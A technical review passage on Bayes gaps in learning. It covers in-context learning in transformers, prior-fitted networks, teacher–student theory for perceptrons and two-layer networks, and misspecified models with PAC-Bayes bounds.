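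In one family, each of the 64 symbols stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and each value follows its own Markov chain. A predictor that uses this structure has to learn 112 free probabilities instead of 4,032. When the table that matches symbols to pairs was the same in every sequence, two-layer transformers came within 0.124 bits of the Bayes predictor at worst, and four-layer transformers within 0.05 bits.

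A harder version, with 16 symbols, used a new random table for every sequence, so the network had to work out from each sequence which symbols belonged together. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs. A Bayes predictor that ignores the pairs has a regret of 0.124 bits, so these networks gained nothing from the hidden structure. Eight-layer transformers trained on four times as many sequences reached 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for the informed Bayes predictor. The larger networks also had a different training schedule, so the experiment does not separate the effects of depth and longer training.

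Feder and Urbanke also trained networks on an equal mixture of three families without revealing which family had produced each sequence. After four symbols, the average Bayes gap was about 0.02 bits with two layers and at most 0.0052 bits with four layers.

### First occurrences and copying

A transformer could have a small average gap and still make systematic errors in particular situations. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out how informed Bayes behaves in specific cases and checked whether the transformers did the same.

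When a symbol appears for the first time, the sequence contains no example of what follows it. In the "shared-base" family, what followed other symbols still helps predict what comes next, because all the transition probabilities of a chain are random variations on one unknown distribution over the symbols. Eight-layer transformers came within 0.015 bits of informed Bayes on these predictions at every setting tested. In a control family without an unknown shared distribution, what followed other symbols doesn't help, and the transformer trained on that family assigned nearly equal probabilities to all symbols.

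Symbol frequencies alone do not explain the shared-base result. A predictor that used only the overall frequency of each symbol did well when the transition probabilities stayed close to the shared distribution. When they varied strongly, its loss after 64 symbols was 0.211 bits higher than that of informed Bayes, while the transformer's was only 0.012 bits higher.

Another case is copying, which means raising the probability of whatever followed the current symbol the last time it appeared. This helps only if the order of the symbols is informative. To measure how much copying helps, Feder and Urbanke trained a second network on shuffled sequences, which keep the symbol counts but destroy the order, and compared the two networks on ordered sequences.

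When every symbol had the same transition probabilities, the network trained on ordered sequences did slightly worse than the one trained on shuffled sequences. Informed Bayes also does slightly worse there than a Bayes predictor that ignores order, because it allows for the possibility that order matters. When transition probabilities varied strongly between symbols, using order reduced the transformer's loss after 64 symbols by 0.263 bits per prediction, compared with 0.262 for informed Bayes.

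These results cover artificial sources and networks of at most 26 million parameters. They concern only the networks' forecasts, so matching the Bayes predictor's loss does not show that a network computes a posterior internally.

### What happens when the tasks repeat

All the earlier experiments with sequences used new parameters for each sequence. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues instead fixed a list of M tasks in advance and drew the task for each training sequence from it. Each task was a linear function of an eight-dimensional input, with a weight vector w drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. Every sequence had new inputs and new noise of variance σ² = 0.25.

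Two Bayes predictors are relevant here. The first has a prior over the M listed tasks only. It averages their weight vectors, giving each w a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(y_j − w·x_j)²/(2σ²))

where the sum runs over the examples in the prompt. The second has the full Gaussian prior from which the list came. Its estimate of the weights is ridge regression,

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs and y contains the targets. The first predictor minimises the training loss. The second is optimal on new tasks.

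With up to about 64 tasks, an eight-layer transformer behaved like the first predictor, near-optimal on the listed tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, even though this left its training loss above the minimum. Training on more sequences per task moved the network towards the first predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and towards ridge regression above it. At 32,768 tasks, the standard training run presented each task about 4,000 times, and the network still matched ridge regression on new tasks.

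At this point the averaging predictor was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the list was not yet long enough for the two to agree. Raventós and colleagues also tested a blurred version of the averaging predictor, replacing each listed task with a small Gaussian cloud of the best possible width. The transformer still did better on new tasks, so blurring does not explain its performance. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold, while making a small network deeper or wider raised it.

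Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because the network does not follow the prior of its training data. The network is still close to Bayesian for the Gaussian prior, so it has almost no Bayes gap on the wider population of tasks. It has a positive gap on the tasks it trained on, because predicting near-optimally for the wider population requires departing from the best predictor for the training tasks.

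### Why the network does not memorise the tasks

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice between the two predictors as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. They model the network's forecast as a weighted average of a memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the listed tasks, and a generalising one, whose prior covers the whole population. After t training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

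γ t^(1−a) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss. ΔK is its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor. The constants γ and a, and an exponent inside ΔK, come from fitting the formula to the network's forecasts.

Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the network generalises. As t grows, the loss term can overtake it, and the network begins to memorise. Adding tasks delays the switch because a longer list is more complex to store and makes the two predictors more alike, which reduces ΔL. Across many linear regression experiments, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. It also fitted a classification task and a task of estimating the contents of an urn.

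The formula conflicts with one conclusion of Raventós and colleagues, because if ΔL is positive, memorising should eventually win, however many tasks there are. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. They add that the switch could take practically forever when the two predictors are nearly identical.

The network's capacity may determine whether the threshold is real or only a very long delay. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on fixed lists of Markov chains and found evidence of two thresholds. With short lists, the networks memorised the chains and never learned to use transition counts on new ones. With lists of intermediate length, they generalised first and later switched to memorising, because the circuit for generalising formed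 sooner. The delay before the switch grew so steeply with the number of chains that Gibson and colleagues extrapolate to a second threshold, beyond which the network never memorises. They attribute this threshold to a limit on how many chains the network can encode and retrieve. Wurgaft and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since wider networks memorised more.

Simplified models that allow exact calculations show similar behaviour. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a threshold for documents generated from a set of topics. Above this threshold, the general solution appears first and is later replaced by the specialised one, but it lasts longer as the number of topics grows. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training loss always falls, but test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.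 A falling training loss therefore doesn't show that a network trained on a fixed list of tasks is approaching the right Bayes predictor for new ones.

### Prior-fitted networks for tables

Prior-fitted networks, which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, are transformers trained on synthetic datasets to make predictions on real data. A designer writes a program that can generate unlimited random datasets, and the transformer learns to predict held-out labels from the labelled examples in each one. Given a new dataset, it returns its predictions in a single pass, without changing its weights. The program defines the prior, and the transformer is trained to approximate the posterior predictive distribution under that prior.

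The best-known example is TabPFN, which works on tables with one row per case and one column per feature. According to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the original version trained on synthetic tables generated by a mixture of random neural networks and random causal models, in which some columns influence others. *TabClustPFN* (2026) lists irregularities of real tables that the synthetic ones imitate: nonlinear interactions between features, noise whose size varies from case to case, and mixtures of numerical and categorical columns.

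TabPFN's architecture also reflects the structure of the problem. According to *MultiModalPFN* (2026), its attention alternates between the features within a row and the values of one feature across rows. The order of rows and columns therefore doesn't affect its predictions, just as it doesn't affect those of the Bayes predictor for independent cases. Test rows can attend only to training rows, so the prediction for one test case does not depend on the others.

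Later versions use richer priors and accept larger tables. TabICL, a related network, also trains on synthetic data with relationships like those in decision trees. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) places both networks among the best at prediction on tables. Researchers also write priors for specialised data. *Survival In-Context* (2026) does this for survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death or relapse.

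The posterior predictive for TabPFN's prior contains an integral that nobody can compute exactly, so the network's Bayes gap is unknown even on its own synthetic tables. Comparing two networks' losses on those tables still shows which is closer to the optimum. Even a zero gap under the prior would by itself guarantee little on real tables, because real data may not resemble the prior the designer chose. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) warns that generic synthetic training may bias predictions of how people choose between alternatives, since the structure of those choices can lie outside the prior.

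### Estimating a quantity efficiently

Researchers often want to estimate one quantity, with a confidence interval, rather than predict new cases. An example is the average treatment effect, the mean change in an outcome if everyone in a population switched from no treatment to treatment. The estimate must account for the unknown ways treatment and outcome depend on other variables. An estimator is semiparametrically efficient if, in large samples, it has the smallest variance possible without assuming a particular form for these relationships. Standard methods achieve this with a correction that statisticians must derive separately for each quantity.

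Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, train a transformer to do without the correction. They simulate many populations, draw a dataset from each, and use the true quantity β₀ as the label. For a dataset of n cases, the network returns an estimate β and a variance V, with the loss

½ log V + n(β₀ − β)²/(2V)

As in the proof of the Bayes-gap identity, the average of (β₀ − β)² for a given dataset is the posterior variance plus the squared distance from β to the posterior mean. The best β is therefore the posterior mean, whatever V is. The best V is then n times the posterior variance.

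Yan and colleagues prove that the posterior mean is efficient if the prior is nearly flat over distances comparable to the sampling error and its complexity K increases slowly with the sample size. K is roughly the number of coefficients needed to describe a simulated population, and K³ must remain small compared with the sample size. If K stayed fixed, the posterior mean would be efficient only among populations that K coefficients can describe.

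The network must also learn this posterior mean. Apart from logarithmic factors, about K² parameters and somewhat more than K² simulated datasets are enough for efficient estimates and valid confidence intervals on almost all populations from the prior. A guarantee for one particular population requires far more datasets, because training controls the average error over simulated datasets, and datasets like those from any one population are rare among them. The paper proves that exp(CK² log n) datasets are then sufficient, for some constant C, and that an exponential number is necessary if the guarantee is to cover every network with a nearly minimal training loss. With K = 5, n = 1,000 and C = 1, K² is 25 and the exponential is about 10⁷⁵.

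In simulations, the trained network generally had lower errors than standard methods, and its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. It took about 0.02 seconds per dataset. Some of the methods it beat are also efficient in large samples, so that efficiency does not explain why it did better than them. Yan and colleagues suspect that their simulators contain information about the unknown relationships, which the standard methods have to estimate from each small dataset. That would help on populations from the same simulator, where the posterior mean has the lowest possible average squared error.

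The network was also tested on a benchmark that combines real records of 747 premature infants with simulated outcomes. Neither the records nor the outcomes came from its training simulator. Its mean absolute error in the average treatment effect was 0.055, the lowest of nine methods. Two other networks trained on simulated data had errors of 0.069 and 1.256.

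## How close does ordinary training come when data are limited?

Most training uses a single dataset from a single task and returns one set of weights. The optimal predictor instead averages predictions over all the weights that are plausible given the data. To measure how much worse a single set of weights predicts, researchers build tasks whose finite-data Bayes risk they can calculate.

### The teacher–student method

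In the teacher–student method, a teacher network with random weights labels n random inputs. A student network learns from these examples without seeing the teacher's weights. The experimenter knows the distribution that the weights came from, and this distribution serves as the prior, so the task has a definite finite-data Bayes risk.

Calculating that risk exactly requires integrating over all the weights at once, which is rarely feasible. The calculation becomes easier when the number of inputs d and the number of examples n both grow with the ratio α = n/d fixed. Chance differences between datasets then average out, and the error depends on a few overlaps, which are normalised inner products between weight vectors.

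Physicists usually find the overlaps with the replica method. They need the average of log Z, where Z is the constant that normalises the posterior. The average of Z^s is easier to calculate when s is a whole number, because Z^s describes s independent copies, or replicas, of the student. The method takes the formula for whole numbers, lets s shrink to zero, and uses

E[log Z] = lim (1/s) log E[Z^s] as s → 0

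The replica method extends a formula from whole numbers of replicas to zero without proving that this step is valid, and it usually also assumes that all replicas are interchangeable. Still, its predictions have a good record on simple models. Opper and Haussler used it in 1991 to derive the optimal learning curve of the perceptron, and Jean Barbier and others proved the result in 2019.

### One weight vector or the average of many

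The perceptron is the simplest teacher. It has a weight vector w\* with independent Gaussian entries, and it labels each Gaussian input x with the sign of w\*·x. The labels contain no noise, so the Bayes risk for someone who knows w\* is zero, and the optimal learner errs only because it has too few examples.

A student with weight vector w disagrees with the teacher on the inputs between their boundaries. If the angle between their weight vectors is θ, these are a fraction θ/π of all inputs. An overlap of r = cos θ therefore gives an error of arccos(r)/π.

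The posterior covers all the weight vectors that label every training example correctly. Let q be the overlap between two vectors drawn at random from it. Given the data, the teacher's vector also follows the posterior distribution, so it behaves like one more draw. A draw's overlap with the teacher is therefore also q, and its error is arccos(q)/π.

Averaging all the draws, each scaled to length 1, gives a vector whose inner product with the teacher is q and whose squared length is also q. Its overlap with the teacher is q/√q = √q, so its error is only

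arccos(√q)/π

All posterior draws share a common part, and each also has its own random part, which averaging removes. In high dimensions, a majority vote over the posterior gives the same labels as the average vector, so the average attains the finite-data Bayes risk.

Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, give the equations that determine q from α. Solving them gives these errors.

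| Examples per input dimension, α | Overlap q | Error of one draw | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 33.8% | 25.4% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 24.0% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 0.93 | 11.8% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 6.2% | 4.4% |

As α grows, the ratio between the two errors approaches √2. Using one random draw then increases the error about as much as throwing away 30% of the data.

### How closely tuned training matches the average

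Ordinary training minimises the training loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², without using the posterior. This is called regularised empirical risk minimisation. Aubin and colleagues prove a formula for its test error that holds for any convex loss, and their simulations with 1,000 input dimensions match the formula closely. The table compares the errors when data are plentiful.

| Learner | Error for large α | Error at α = 100 |
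|---|---|---|
| Posterior average (optimal) | 0.442/α | 0.44% |
| Maximum margin | 0.500/α | 0.50% |
| One posterior draw | 0.625/α | 0.62% |
| Least squares, any λ | 0.240/√α | 2.4% |

The maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression and the hinge loss both converge to it as λ shrinks to zero. With the best λ for each α, logistic regression has a lower error rate than the maximum-margin classifier, within about 0.00001 of the optimum. The best λ falls towards zero as data accumulate, and if λ is kept fixed, the error no longer falls as 1/α.

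On this task, the average over the infinitely many weight vectors that fit the data is itself a single weight vector, so one trained vector can match it. Training only has to find a vector near the middle of that set, and losses that push the boundary away from the examples tend to do this. Aubin and colleagues also use the known prior and labelling rule to design a loss and penalty whose minimiser provably attains the optimum. On other tasks, training can fall short of the optimum, as it did in single-location regression with one pair of attention vectors.

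Least squares does badly because it fits ±1 labels with a continuous score. If z is the teacher's score, scaled to variance 1, the best linear fit to its sign is √(2/π)z. This leaves a residual variance of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, which acts like label noise even though the labels are noiseless. The residual turns the fitted vector away from the teacher by an angle of about √((π/2 − 1)/α), and dividing by π gives the 0.240/√α in the table.

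Standard worst-case bounds based on the complexity of the model class would not have predicted these differences, because they guarantee only a rate of 1/√α for all of these learners, including the ones that achieve 1/α. The good performance of logistic regression also depends on the teacher. It did very poorly when Aubin and colleagues used a teacher whose classes no flat boundary can separate.

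### Wide two-layer networks

A perceptron has no hidden neurons, so it cannot learn features. Three papers from 2025 extend the comparison to networks that can. The first, by Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, considers a teacher with d inputs and k hidden neurons:

y = (1/√k) Σ_i v_i σ(w_i·x/√d) + noise

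Here σ is the activation function, w_i holds the input weights of neuron i, and v_i is its output weight. The width k grows in proportion to d, and the number of examples n in proportion to d², so the numbers of examples and weights are comparable. A typical experiment in the follow-up, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), has d = 150 inputs and k = 75 hidden neurons, which gives 11,250 input weights. At n/d² = 1, the student has 22,500 examples.

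The optimal student goes through a learning transition as n/d² increases. The teacher's function can be expanded in polynomials of the input. The linear part has d coefficients and the quadratic part about d²/2, so a student with about d² examples can estimate them directly. The cubic part has on the order of d³ coefficients, far too many to estimate individually. With few examples, the best student therefore learns a quadratic approximation of the teacher and treats the rest as noise. But all the higher coefficients depend on the same kd weights, which the student can identify with enough data. Its hidden neurons then align with the teacher's, which is called specialisation, and the error falls faster.

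With tanh neurons, whose activation function has no quadratic part, the optimal error stays flat until the transition and then drops suddenly. If the output weights v_i are all equal, almost all the neurons specialise together. If they differ, the neurons with the largest output weights specialise first, because they have the most influence on the labels. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), the third paper, extends the theory to deeper networks and finds that layers near the input need less data to specialise than later ones.

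To compare trained networks with the optimum, Barbier and colleagues used the fact that, under squared loss, the excess risk of one posterior draw is exactly twice that of the posterior average. This holds because the teacher and the draw vary independently around the same mean. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which generates draws by simulating the motion of a particle. They also trained networks with Adam, a standard optimiser, and recorded the lowest test error at any point in training, which makes Adam's results look slightly better than they are.

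With ReLU neurons and equal output weights, sampling that started near the teacher's weights followed the optimal curve, but sampling from a random start never specialised. Adam's excess risk was about twice that of the best unspecialised predictor, as if it had returned one random draw from an unspecialised posterior. With tanh neurons, sampling specialised from either start, but Adam's error was more than twice that of a posterior draw. Adam did better when the output weights varied. With Gaussian output weights and many examples, its excess risk was less than twice that of the best unspecialised predictor.

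Unlike the perceptron results, these curves rely on the replica method and further approximations. Barbier and colleagues did not at first expect their two-layer formulas to be exact. In the paper on deeper networks, they conjecture that the two-layer formulas are exact for activations with no quadratic part, such as tanh, and give a partial proof. They can neither confirm nor rule out exactness for ReLU. A rigorous solution exists for networks with a purely quadratic activation and Gaussian weights, and specialisation is impossible in them. The formulas still seem to predict specialisation in narrower networks of this kind, although numerical error may be responsible.

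*Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with many hidden neurons but far fewer neurons than inputs. It compares plain gradient descent with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each step and, if run long enough, samples from a posterior-like distribution. Gradient descent had a test error equivalent to that of a single Langevin sample when the noise was small, and approaching the optimum required tuning the penalty on the weights. These predictions also come from the replica method, and simulations support them.

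### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Many tasks require a learner to apply a general rule and also remember individual exceptions, as with regular and irregular verbs. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, build a teacher–student task with both. A perceptron teacher labels a fraction 1 − ε of the training examples. The rest are "facts" with random labels, and the training data don't identify which examples they are.

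The rule error is the error on new inputs, and the recall error is the error on the training facts. The finite-data Bayes risk applies to the rule error. For this error, the facts act as label noise that flips a fraction ε/2 of the labels. The table shows the rule errors with 10% facts, 2.2 examples per input dimension, and λ tuned to minimise the rule error.

| Learner | Rule error | Bayes gap |
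|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.2008 | 0 |
| Hinge loss, ReLU kernel | 0.2031 | 0.0023 |
| Least squares, perceptron or ReLU kernel | 0.2084 | 0.0076 |
| Hinge loss, perceptron | 0.2094 | 0.0086 |

The gaps are all below one percentage point, but the learners differ greatly in recall. No value of λ gives the perceptron reasonably low error on both the rule and the facts. A kernel method fits a linear model to a fixed set of nonlinear features, here those of infinitely many random ReLU neurons. It can recall every fact if λ is close to zero.

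The kernel can store exceptions because, in high dimensions, a new input is almost perpendicular to every training input. The nonlinear part of the kernel then has a noticeable effect only on an example's similarity to itself. It lets the model adjust its answer at each training input while barely changing its answers elsewhere. For new inputs, it acts like an extra penalty of size μ\*², where μ\* measures the strength of the nonlinear part. Let μ₁ be the strength of the linear part. Least squares has its lowest rule error when

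λ + μ\*² = μ₁²(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

When facts make up 10% of the data, the right-hand side is 0.94μ₁². A kernel whose μ\*² equals this value needs no explicit penalty, so it recalls every fact and reaches the lowest rule error available to least squares. If μ\*² is smaller, the best λ is positive and the model fails to recall some facts. If μ\*² is larger, the built-in penalty is too strong and the rule error rises.

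That lowest error is still above the optimum, and the ratio between them grows with the data. With 10% facts, the optimal rule error falls as 0.67/α, while the least-squares error falls as 0.31/√α for every kernel and every λ. At α = 100, the errors are 0.67% and 3.1%. Numerical results suggest that the error with hinge loss also falls only as 1/√α once there are any facts, although it falls as 1/α without them. Farné and colleagues note that a specially designed loss like the one in Aubin and colleagues' proof would restore the optimal rate, but the resulting model could not store the facts. They leave open whether any network can do both. Their optimal curve follows from proved equations, whereas the kernel results come from the replica method.

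They also tried the task on CIFAR-10 photographs. The rule was telling cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 pictures of cars. After training each network, they froze its features and refitted the last layer with different penalties. With random features, the model failed to recall many of the car labels when the penalty was the best one for cats and dogs. With the features learned by a four-layer network, the best model for cats and dogs also recalled every car label. This task may be easier than the theoretical one, because a network can recognise a car as an exception, whereas the theoretical facts look like any other input.

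### When the data suffice but known algorithms fail

Efficient algorithms attain the finite-data Bayes risk of the Gaussian perceptron, but they may no longer do so if every weight must be +1 or −1. A wrong weight vector whose overlap with the teacher is r fits all n examples with probability (1 − arccos(r)/π)ⁿ. The expected number of wrong vectors that fit every example tends to zero once there are more than about 1.45 examples per weight. The teacher is then almost certainly the only vector that fits, so the finite-data Bayes risk also tends to zero. However, finding the teacher by exhaustive search could require checking 2^d vectors, where d is the number of weights.

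A hard phase, like the one in single-location regression, is a range of sample sizes in which the data determine a good predictor but the best known efficient algorithms fail to find it. At these sample sizes, part of the Bayes gap is computational, and a learner with unlimited computing time could remove that part without more data.

*On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina, 2026) studies one kind of obstacle, the overlap gap property. The property holds when a group of weight vectors that all fit the training data can be very similar to one another or very different, but never in between. It rules out only stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the data change slightly, because such an algorithm would have to pass through the forbidden range as the data gradually changed.

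In the perceptron with ±1 weights, methods for sampling from the posterior get trapped because typical solutions are isolated points. Other algorithms can still find solutions in rare regions where many lie close together. Using the replica method, Malatesta and colleagues find that these dense regions persist at larger sample sizes if the student may misclassify some training examples. Their message-passing algorithm, which repeatedly updates estimates of the individual weights, found students that generalised well at sample sizes where both an exact fit and the teacher are hard to find. Requiring zero training error can therefore make a good predictor harder to find.

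For two-layer networks, the evidence for hard phases comes from the failures of particular algorithms.

| Task | Algorithms that the claim covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron with ±1 weights, exact fit | Stable algorithms | Overlap gap, located with the replica method |
| Narrow two-layer network | Langevin dynamics and similar samplers | Replica method and simulations |
| Wide network, ±1 input weights, discrete output weights | Metropolis–Hastings sampling | Specialised only when started near the teacher |
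| Wide network, Gaussian input weights, discrete output weights | Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Training time grew exponentially with d where they specialised |
| Wide network, Gaussian input and output weights | None established | Experiments were inconclusive |

Metropolis–Hastings sampling proposes small random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects each one. The exponential times for Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were extrapolated from networks of limited size. Both algorithms specialised only when the label noise was fairly small.

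These results do not rule out an efficient algorithm of a different kind. For wide networks, Barbier and colleagues adapted a message-passing method called GAMP-RIE that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. It matches the best unspecialised predictor at every sample size but by design cannot specialise. It is not known whether any polynomial-time method can do better on the hard targets.

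## How large is the gap when the model is misspecified?

When the truth lies outside the model's family, the gap would persist even with unlimited computing time and data, unlike the computational gap in a hard phase. Its size depends on how far the family is from the truth and on how the learner weights the family's members when it predicts.

### The nearest member of a wrong family

Let p be the true distribution and p_θ the member of the family with parameter θ. By the log-loss identity, the risk of that member is

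L(θ) = H(p) + D(p‖p_θ)

The entropy H(p) is the same for every member, so the best member is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. That smallest divergence is the family's approximation error under log loss, and it corresponds to the 0.089 gap between the best straight line and the parabola.

Under regularity conditions, learning converges to this nearest member. As n grows, the average training loss at each θ approaches L(θ), so the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the θ that minimizes L(θ), as Halbert White showed in 1982. For a Bayesian learner, the log ratio of two members' posterior probabilities grows like n times the difference between their divergences, so the nearest member soon has almost all the probability. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces this result to a 1966 paper by Berk and later work by Kleijn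 and van der Vaart.

Suppose a source of zeros and ones repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9. A predictor that uses this probability has an expected log loss of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits per symbol. A misspecified model might instead treat the symbols as independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias. Zeros and ones are equally common in the long run, so the best-fitting coin is fair, with a loss of 1 bit per symbol. The loss is still 1 bit after a million symbols, because the model cannot use the mutual information between neighbouring symbols, which is equal to the gap of 0.531 bits.

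The model's own output does not reveal this. A fair coin has an expected loss of 1 bit, and the model's loss is also 1 bit. However, the model's uncertainty about the bias is too small. Long runs of equal symbols make the variance of the observed frequency of ones nine times what it would be for independent tosses. After 900 symbols, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.017, while the standard deviation of the frequency across sequences is 0.05. Jewson gives the general result that, under misspecification, the spread of the posterior no longer matches the sampling variation of the estimate, so a 95% credible interval need not contain the nearest parameter 95% of the time.

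Which member of the family is nearest also depends on the loss. Log loss grows without limit as the forecast probability goes to zero, so a few extreme values can move the nearest member a long way. If 99% of readings come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a faulty sensor reports 100 in the remaining 1%, the nearest normal distribution with variance 1 has mean 1. Jewson reviews methods that replace log loss with a loss that large outliers barely affect. These methods select a different member of the same family, which describes the ordinary readings better.

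### A posterior that gets worse with more data

Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, with equal prior probability. Either bias alone gives an expected loss of 1.32 bits per toss. An equal mixture of the two forecasts 0.5 and has an expected loss of 1 bit per toss, which is the Bayes risk.

The learner starts with this mixture, but each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After n tosses, the number of heads typically differs from the number of tails by about √n, and a difference of four gives odds of 256 to 1. The posterior therefore puts almost all its weight on one candidate, and a long enough run of the opposite face moves that weight to the other.

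| Tosses seen | Expected log loss on the next toss (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.100 |
| 10 | 1.206 |
| 100 | 1.282 |
| 1,000 | 1.309 |
| Limit | 1.322 |

In a well-specified model, the expected loss of the posterior predictive never rises as data accumulate. Here it rises with each row of the table, because Bayes' rule weights the candidates as if one of them were true.

### Inferential and predictive risk

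Let ρ be any distribution over the parameters, such as a posterior. There are two ways to score it. Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, call them the inferential risk and the predictive risk:

inferential risk = E_ρ[L(θ)] = E_ρ E[−log p(X|θ)]

predictive risk = E[−log E_ρ p(X|θ)]

The inferential risk is the average loss from forecasting with a single θ drawn from ρ. The predictive risk is the loss of the forecast averaged over ρ. Because −log is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the predictive risk never exceeds the inferential risk.

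For the fair coin, the inferential risk is 1.32 bits for every weighting of the two candidates, so it gives no reason to prefer the equal mixture. The predictive risk is 1 bit for equal weights and 1.32 bits when all the weight is on one candidate.

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, explains why minimising the inferential risk leads to bad forecasts. This risk is linear in ρ, so a single parameter value always attains its minimum, even if averaging several would predict better. Masegosa proves that minimising the inferential risk also minimises the predictive risk exactly when no mixture is closer to the truth than the best single member. This condition holds for a well-specified family, because its best member has zero divergence from the truth.

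Averaging can close the gap when a model assumes too little noise. Suppose measurements are normal with variance 4, and the model fixes the variance at 1 and learns only the mean. The best single mean has a gap of 1.16 bits per measurement. If ρ spreads the mean with a variance of 3, the averaged forecast has variance 1 + 3 = 4 and the gap is zero. But the Bayesian posterior for the mean has a variance of about 1/n, which gets further from 3 as the data grow.

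Averaging does not always help. A fixed weighted average of coins still does not use the last symbol, so it cannot recover any of the 0.531 bits in the repeating source. An average of straight lines is also a straight line, so under squared loss it fits a parabola no better than the best single line.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

A learner cannot compute either risk, because both depend on the unknown true distribution. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory uses the training data to bound the inferential risk. In what follows, L̂(θ) is the average training log loss, with natural logarithms, and π is a prior chosen before seeing the data.

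The proof has two steps. For any function g of the parameters, Jensen's inequality gives

E_ρ[g(θ)] ≤ D(ρ‖π) + log E_π[e^(g(θ))]

Take g(θ) = n(L(θ) − L̂(θ)), which measures how much the training data flatter θ. The last term then depends on the training data but not on ρ. Let Ψ be the logarithm of the average of E_π[e^(g(θ))] over training sets. By Markov's inequality, the last term exceeds Ψ + log(1/ξ) with probability at most ξ. So with probability at least 1 − ξ, for all ρ at once,

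E_ρ[L(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[L̂(θ)] + (D(ρ‖π) + Ψ + log(1/ξ))/n

To minimise the right-hand side, we need only the two terms that involve ρ. Multiplied by n, they are

n E_ρ[L̂(θ)] + D(ρ‖π) = D(ρ‖posterior) − log p(data)

where p(data) is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. The minimum is at ρ = posterior. The Bayesian posterior is therefore the best choice by this criterion whether or not the model is right, and Jewson presents the same identity as a justification for using Bayes' rule with a model known to be wrong. Masegosa draws the opposite conclusion. The posterior minimises a bound on the inferential risk, and under misspecification that can be far above the predictive risk.

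### An oracle inequality

The identity also shows how badly a Bayesian learner can do under log loss. Suppose the learner forecasts each example from the ones before it. By the product rule of probability, its total loss over n examples is exactly −log p(data). Since D(ρ‖posterior) is never negative, this total is at most n E_ρ[L̂(θ)] + D(ρ‖π) for every ρ. Averaging over training sets and dividing by n gives

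average risk ≤ min over ρ of { E_ρ[L(θ)] + D(ρ‖π)/n }

where the left-hand side averages the learner's risk over the n steps. This is an oracle inequality, a bound on a learner's risk by that of the best choice someone with full knowledge could make within the class, plus a term for complexity. If member j has prior probability π_j, putting all of ρ on it gives the simpler bound L(θ_j) + log(1/π_j)/n. For a smooth family with d parameters, the complexity term is about (d/2)(log n)/n.

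The proof holds even when the truth is outside the model family. Subtracting the Bayes risk from both sides leaves the approximation error plus a complexity term that vanishes with more data. Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the Bayes gap of a simplified transformer has the same form.

On any sequence of 1,000 symbols, a learner with a uniform prior over coin biases has a total loss at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, higher than that of the best fixed bias chosen in hindsight. For the repeating source, ignoring the dependence between neighbouring symbols adds about 531 bits to the loss.

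For the fair coin, the inequality guarantees a loss of at most 1.32 bits plus 1/n, and in the table the loss rises towards that limit. The learner does no worse than the best single candidate, but the guarantee does not cover the mixture that would lose only 1 bit.

### Losses that reward a useful mixture

Masegosa's remedy is a tighter version of Jensen's inequality. It subtracts a variance term from the inferential risk:

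predictive risk ≤ E_ρ[L(θ)] − V(ρ)

V(ρ) is large when members with substantial weight give different probabilities to the same outcome, so minimising the new bound favours disagreement between them. For the fair coin with equal weights, V is 0.10 bits, which lowers the bound from 1.32 to 1.22 bits. This is still well above the true value of 1 bit, but the bound's minimum is now at the right mixture.

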